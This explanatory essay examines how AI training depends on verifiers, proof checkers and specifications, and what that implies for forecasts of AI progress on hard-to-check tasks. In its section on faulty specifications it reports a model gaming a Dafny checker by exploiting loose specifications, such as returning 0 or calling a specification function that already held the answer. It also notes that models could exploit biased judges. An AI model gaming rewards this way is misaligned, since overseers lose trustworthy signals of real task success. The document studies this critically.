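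With extensive search, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's judgment. The results are strong evidence that joint training can work, but they don't show that it was necessary, because the experiments didn't include a generator trained against a frozen verifier.

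### Small verifiers for large generators

Rebuilding a verifier takes less compute if it can stay much smaller than the generator. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to help select among programs written by a 235-billion-parameter model. The verifier takes two programs at a time and runs them to search for an input on which their outputs differ, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. All the candidate programs then run on the inputs it has found, and the winner is the program that gives the most common output on the most inputs.

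On OJBench, a set of hard contest problems, this raised the large model's success rate from 37.1 percent for a randomly chosen program to 48.6 percent for the best of 64. Training the verifier mattered more than its size. In a comparison with fewer inputs, the trained verifier brought the success rate to 47.3 percent, while untrained models with 30 and 235 billion parameters brought it to 43.3 and 43.2 percent.

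The small verifier had help from the 235-billion-parameter model, as it first learned from about 60,000 of that model's successful searches. The vote also fails when most of the programs share a mistake. Ma and colleagues used the vote only to select among finished programs. As a training reward, it would have the same weakness as majority voting.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well small verifiers judge programs from stronger generators. Each verifier had to pick the one correct program from two to five candidates without running any. In training, all the programs came from weaker models, and the wrong ones failed at least half of their tests. The table shows how often the best verifier of each size chose correctly.

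| Verifier's parameters | Weaker models' programs | Stronger models' programs | Weaker models' programs, with the wrong ones nearly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

Venkatkrishna and colleagues report an average drop of 4.85 percent for stronger generators and 14.2 percent for nearly right programs, meaning those that pass 70 to 90 percent of their tests. They take the 4.85 percent drop as a sign that small verifiers can supervise much larger generators.

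That figure is probably too optimistic, because the stronger models' wrong programs in this test also failed at least half of their tests. In practice, a stronger generator's mistakes are likely to be closer to right, so a verifier would face both difficulties at once. This may be why Zhou and colleagues, who didn't control how wrong the answers were, found that judges missed many more of a strong generator's errors. If so, a larger generator needs a better verifier mainly because its errors are subtler.

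### How far people can withdraw

The automatic labelling in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is one of many ways to reduce the human work in training. Yang and colleagues' August 2026 survey orders these methods into five levels.

| Level | Where verdicts and tasks come from |
|---|---|
| L0 | People supply an answer, preference or test for each task |
| L1 | A reusable judge applies human criteria to many answers |
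| L2 | Verdicts come from other evidence, such as agreement among a model's answers or the result of running a program, but people still supply most tasks |
| L3 | The training process also generates or selects its own tasks and environments |
| L4 | Verdicts, tasks and generator adapt together, while people set goals and safety limits and make independent checks |

The ladder describes who does the recurring work. A higher level doesn't mean a more capable or more reliable system, and one system can span several levels. Yang and colleagues place *DeepSeekMath-V2* at L1 because its verifier applies standards that people wrote. By their definitions, the reference solutions in *ReVeal* belong to L0, even though a program does the scoring.

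Each step up the ladder also removes a source of correction. Yang and colleagues warn that at L4, generators and verifiers may adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. This drift is hard to notice from inside the training process because rewards rise and the verifier finds fewer faults, as would also happen if the generator were really improving.

Some features of *DeepSeekMath-V2* make drift possible. From the second round onwards, each verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's verifier and generator, so the new verifier and the generator could easily share blind spots. The team reports that the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the meta-verifier was added to its training, but the meta-verifier also measured that improvement. The experts provide better evidence against drift. They graded the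 competition proofs, and the team reports that their judgments agreed well with the automatic labels.

Guarding against drift may take little human work, but the check has to stay independent of training. For example, a developer can have experts grade a small sample of answers in every round and keep their grades out of the training reward. Otherwise, the generator would start to train against those grades as well. The survey recommends evaluating the generator, the feedback and the tasks separately, so that a good score in one doesn't mask a failure in another.

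### Proof checkers

The proof checker in a proof assistant such as Lean is a counterexample to the Qwen Team's claim that no fixed reward function stays effective. A person or model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A stronger prover can find proofs that a weaker one would miss, but it can't make an invalid step valid. Unless the checker has a bug, its false positive rate is zero for every prover.

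The team supports its view with Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no verifier can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as it should. A proof checker avoids this problem because the generator has to supply the proof. The checker rejects a correct program submitted without a proof, but it won't certify an incorrect one.

In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, the computer scientist Clark Barrett contrasts formal verification with testing tools, which find many problems but leave their users "never quite sure" that none remain. Barrett co-founded a company that offers formal verification, so he has an interest in the comparison, but his point is correct because a proof can cover all inputs, while tests cover only some.

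In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) recounts how quickly provers have improved under such rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formally verified proofs. In 2025 Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard. It also proved, in Lean, problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades.

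Lean applies the same rules to a student's exercise as to a proof that people had failed to find for decades, no matter how the developer trained the prover. It could therefore check proofs for these problems without being able to solve them itself.

Even a perfect proof checker can saturate as a training reward, but the developer can then keep the same checker and only needs new statements for the model to prove. The supply of these statements has to keep up with the model as it improves.

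The guarantee holds only if the developer stops the prover from changing the statement or adding its own assumptions, since anything follows from a false assumption. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. For a famous theorem, experts can usually do this by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which are much shorter than the proof. This is harder for software because the statement is a specification of everything the program should do.

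### When the specification is at fault

An experiment in Tan's thesis shows the effect of a poor specification. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its specification. Each of the 618 training tasks was a programming problem with an English description and a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if the checker verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it altered the specification or switched off the proof.

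On 265 new tasks, the average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent of the maximum. Tan examined the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that some specifications allowed a program to pass without solving the problem. In one packing problem, the specification required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program did this by calling a function in the specification that already computed it.

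The checker was right both times, because the programs met their specifications. They were false positives only when judged against the English descriptions, which the checker wasn't given. The rules against cheating didn't help, because the model hadn't changed the specifications. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the overall gain came from such shortcuts.

Tan kept the same checker and improved the set of tasks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description and for how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. In a new run on those tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks started at 0.3 percent, peaked at 24.7 and ended at 9.7. The fall from 58.1 percent doesn't measure the earlier cheating, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources.

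A further run produced verified programs for 31.1 percent of the unseen tasks. The thesis presents this as an improvement on 9.7 percent, but the new run used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed four attempts per task, showing the model the checker's error messages between attempts. The messages seem to have helped little with repairs, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged attempts on unseen tasks came on the first try. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with a nearly empty one.

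A fairly small model was able to exploit these specifications. A bad specification can therefore fail for weak and strong generators alike, and developers can't put off repairing it until the generator improves. Stronger generators also make specifications harder to get right, because people will want them to write larger programs. Even experts are slow to write precise statements. Tan cites a project to formalize a result in advanced mathematics, in which a team of mathematicians needed a month to translate a single key theorem into Lean, without its proof.

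Filtering the tasks with a language model also brings back a fallible judge. But this judge checks each specification once, before training starts, and never scores the generator's answers. The generator can exploit any bad specification that passes the filter, but it gets no reward for misleading the judge.

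## What the argument implies for forecasts of AI progress

A proof checker can verify proofs from a prover of any strength, but no comparable tool exists for legal briefs or business plans. Forecasters disagree about how much this will slow AI progress. If supervision limits progress, models should keep improving quickly in mathematics, and their performance on work that is hard to check should fall further behind. If larger models and more training can make up for poor supervision, that gap should close.

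### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes. They call them substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. Let c be a model's capacity, s the quality of its supervision and P its performance, with all three equal to 1 today. The two extreme models of progress are

strict complements: P = min(c, s)

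perfect substitutes: P = (c + s) / 2

If capacity grows tenfold over some period while supervision doubles, performance under strict complements also doubles, because supervision is the scarcer input and most of the new capacity goes unused. Under perfect substitutes, performance grows sixfold. The table repeats this growth for three periods and adds two intermediate models, the harmonic mean 2/(1/c + 1/s) and the geometric mean √(cs). The last column gives the highest P that capacity alone could reach if supervision stayed at 1.

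| Model | After one period | After two | After three | Limit with fixed supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict complements | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.3 | 7.7 | 15.9 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 | 20 | 89 | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 6 | 52 | 504 | none |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 3 after one period and by a factor of 63 after three periods. The first two rows have the ceiling described in the strong claim about supervision. The geometric mean has only the diminishing returns described in the middle claim.

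Past growth may not show which model is right. If supervision starts at 5 instead of 1, the first period raises c from 1 to 10 and s from 5 to 10, so performance grows tenfold even with strict complements. In the second period, c reaches 100 but s reaches only 20, so performance doubles, whereas a forecaster extrapolating from the first period would have predicted another tenfold increase.

Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* contrasts this kind of extrapolation with reasoning from first principles, such as how much training data a task has and how hard its reward signals are to obtain. Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was a century or more away.

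Complements can also limit a whole job. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, John Schulman says that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times more productive. Whatever the model does badly, including checking its own work, then limits the pace of the research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and a model makes it 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

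### A delay of a couple of years

Todd (2026) thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, and that four more years of existing trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them. Todd's essay, *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, gives two reasons. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and skills that models learn on easily checked tasks carry over to others. Many people expect AI to become superhuman only where its answers are easy to check, but Todd argues that they confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it.

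We can roughly estimate the delay from the extra rollouts that a noisy verifier requires. It needs about 6.3 times as many at an error rate of 30 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent. If developers quadruple the computation they use for reinforcement learning every year, they could make up for the lower error rate in 1.3 years and the higher one in 2.3. We would therefore expect a lag of about a couple of years if random errors were the only obstacle.

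Some tasks have other obstacles. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, which it compares to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on the post expects AI to take over tasks much sooner if they are merely expensive to verify. Todd's first reason applies best to such tasks, because a larger budget buys more verdicts.

The second reason depends on how far skills transfer. In Patel's discussion, Beren Millidge describes a future in which AI masters everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but still does worse in real use. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

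Todd adds that progress could be much faster if researchers found more efficient learning algorithms. Since finding them is probably a verifiable task, Todd thinks it could take as little as a year. But researchers can easily check an algorithm only on tasks that have good tests. To find out whether it also learns good political judgment from a few examples, they would need a way to recognize that judgment.

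### A lower plateau

Toby Ord, whose essay for Oxford AIGI stressed how little information outcome rewards carry, was less optimistic in June 2026. He expected AI performance on hard-to-verify tasks to follow a different curve and level off at a lower point.

A plateau is most plausible where a verifier's errors follow a pattern. If judges of business strategies are swayed by confident writing, for instance, more training may produce more confident writing without better strategies. The plateau could be above human level, because people can often recognize better work than they can produce. But a judge trained only on people's verdicts may be unable to guide a model far beyond what people recognize as good.

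Delayed progress can look the same for years as progress that will level off at a lower score. In an invented example, scores on easily checked tasks follow the S-shaped curve 100/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is the number of years from now. In one version, scores on hard-to-check tasks follow the same curve two years later. In the other, they follow 50/(1 + e^(−(t − 1.3))), which never rises above 50.

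| Years from now | Easily checked tasks | Hard to check, delayed | Hard to check, lower plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 50 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 | 21 |
| 2 | 88 | 50 | 33 |
| 4 | 98 | 88 | 47 |

No real benchmark could distinguish today's scores of 12 and 11, but after two years the difference would be 17 points, which a good benchmark should detect. Rapid improvement from a low score is therefore strong evidence against the view that progress on hard-to-check tasks has stalled, but weak evidence against a plateau.

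### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must be verifiable and also "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. The main example is computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and applications. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, but Patel observed in June 2026 that models were improving at such tasks much more slowly than at coding.

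A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this currently takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects fast progress once models can build the copies themselves. The difficulty of repeating web tasks is only part of the problem. Pretraining data also contains less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

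Other skills are harder to practise. Running a business or winning a court case or an election involves real people, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun an election many times, changing one decision each time, to find out which decisions mattered.

Thinking Machines Lab's training run on competition mathematics used 320,000 rollouts. If each took ten minutes and 1,000 ran at once, they would take a little over two days. If each rollout were a year of running a company, they would take 320 years. Judging each year's results perfectly would not shorten this. A larger model would not shorten it either, unless it could learn from far fewer rollouts or practise in a realistic simulation.

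Patel considers two ways a model could learn to do its job better. In the first, a model works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the work was good, self-distillation transfers what the model learned that week into its parameters. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, models could improve mainly through such experience. In the second, which Patel calls dreaming and considers more speculative, a model builds simulations of its job and trains in them. EfficientZero is a precedent. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step.

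Both methods still need a verifier. One relies on a person's verdict, given as a thumbs up, and the other uses a simulated election as a proxy for a real one. A model that trains in the simulation for long enough may learn to win over the simulated voters with tactics that would fail with real ones.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument about deployment. He says models can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra asks in reply whether models might learn general skills from games, code and simulations and apply them to work where data is hard to collect. Patel considers this an open question and the main bet that AI labs are making.

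### Progress on hard-to-check tasks

Todd has assembled results from tasks that many people would call unverifiable.

| Test | Basis of the score | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA, over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety | Agreement with experts' ratings of each argument | On trend to match experts in the first half of 2028 |
| A test of research taste in AI | Performance reached with a given amount of computation | Faster improvement since about the start of 2026 |
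| Harvey LAB, realistic legal work | Tasks completed | None for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, about 16 percent for GPT-6.2 by November |
| Creative writing on Text Arena | People's choices between two texts | Steady improvement, with one brief decline |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves only at mathematics and coding. Todd reports further evidence against it, that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. However, Todd allows that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

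The tests are less informative about tasks that really have no verifier, because each test has some way to tell good answers from bad. A computer can calculate the score on the test of research taste. In LMCA, models judge arguments, which may be easier than devising them, and because it measures agreement with experts, it can't show that a model has surpassed them. Readers' choices measure how much people like a text, which is a proxy that models can learn to exploit. The two legal scores also seem to come from different versions of the benchmark, so part of the rise may reflect changes to the test.

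In an older result from OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on olympiad questions and 25 percent on research tasks graded against detailed criteria. Because these scores come from a single date, the gap could mean that progress on research tasks is delayed, that it has reached a plateau, or that the research questions are harder.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers real research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. If that rate rose steadily, it reached 23 percent, the shorter tasks' March rate, in about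 three months. Longer work usually takes longer to review, so this short lag favours Todd's view, although length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is to check.

The differences in success rate between kinds of task don't fit any of the three views neatly. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Tests can show whether such code works and how fast it is, so a simple theory based on verifiability would predict a high success rate. The rate was probably low because such code is hard to write, even if it is easy to check.

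AI agents' research judgment seems to lag behind their execution. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If that account is right, the lag may be short even for ideas, though a few interviews can't establish a trend.

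Evidence on research as a whole is mixed. The Rundown AI also describes an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought that help from AI explained most of the acceleration, but the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from the InnovationEval benchmark.

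### Why the comparisons can mislead

Models may improve faster on checkable tasks partly because developers train them most heavily where feedback is easy to get. Suppose every doubling of training adds 5 points to the score on any task. If a developer increases training 16-fold on coding and 4-fold on legal work, the coding score rises by 20 points and the legal score by 10, even though training is equally effective for both. Todd would expect the gap to close once developers train more on legal work, while Ord would expect the extra training to bring diminishing gains.

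Part of the recent speedup on checkable tasks may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the length of the software tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that share rises from 1 to 50 percent, compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold even if the total budget stays constant. After that, it can at most double unless the total budget grows.

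Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, which tasks improved more can depend on how improvement is measured. Between March and October, OpenAI's success rate rose by about the same amount on the shorter tasks (23 points) and the longer ones (22 points), but in relative terms it doubled on the shorter tasks and grew 2.7-fold on the longer ones. Todd's claim about a lag of a couple of years avoids part of this problem, because a lag requires only the dates on which models reached expert level at each kind of task.

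All-or-nothing scores can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a legal task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 70 percent, it completes the whole task in less than 0.1 percent of attempts. At 80 percent it completes the task in about 1 percent of attempts, and at 90 percent in about 12 percent. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports how 12 models from a three-year period performed on one research-reproduction task. A detailed measure showed a predictable trend, while a yes-or-no judgment made the ability seem to appear abruptly. The earliest attempts were so poor that a check would have had nothing to grade, which made the task itself seem unverifiable. Some tasks that look uncheckable today may therefore become checkable as models improve.

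Measurements of AI progress are also less reliable where checking is hard. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's report from September left uncertain outcomes out of its charts of success rates. Suppose 40 of 100 coding tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain. The chart would show 50 percent, and the true rate would lie between 40 and 60 percent. If 20 of 100 strategy tasks succeed, 20 fail and 60 are uncertain, the chart would still show 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Using models as graders doesn't remove the uncertainty. Anthropic's index of how much research work Claude leads, for example, relies partly on Claude's ratings.

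Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research. They found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The clearest successes they describe have an automatic verifier. AlphaEvolve, for example, ranks programs by running tests on them. Verifiers may help systems make discoveries, but they also make discoveries easier to recognize. Recognizing progress is likely to get harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

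### What to look for by the end of 2028

Todd makes the most definite forecast, which is that models should match experts on LMCA around the first half of 2028 and complete a much larger share of the legal tasks. That result would be more convincing if the models also did well on new tasks, graded by experts who had no part in the training and didn't know which answers came from a model. If all this happened after developers had enlarged their models and training runs but barely improved their judges, it would be good evidence that capacity can substitute for supervision.

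Ord's forecast would be supported if scores on hard-to-check tasks leveled off despite increased spending on training for them, while scores on easily checked tasks kept improving. The benchmark would need a known upper limit. If two experts agree on only 80 percent of arguments, a model that agrees with one of them 80 percent of the time may have reached the limit of the test rather than its own. A widening gap between the scores given by the judge used in training and those given by independent experts would suggest that poor supervision caused the plateau.

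Researchers can test Patel's view by comparing tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how easily a model can repeat them. On this view, progress in computer use should speed up once developers have cheap, accurate copies of common websites, while progress on tasks such as running a shop for a year should be much slower, even though profits are easy to measure. Success in such slow tasks after months of updates from real work would support Patel's forecast about learning on the job. If a model trained only on short, simulated tasks could run a real shop profitably for a year, that would suggest skills transfer much further than Patel expects.
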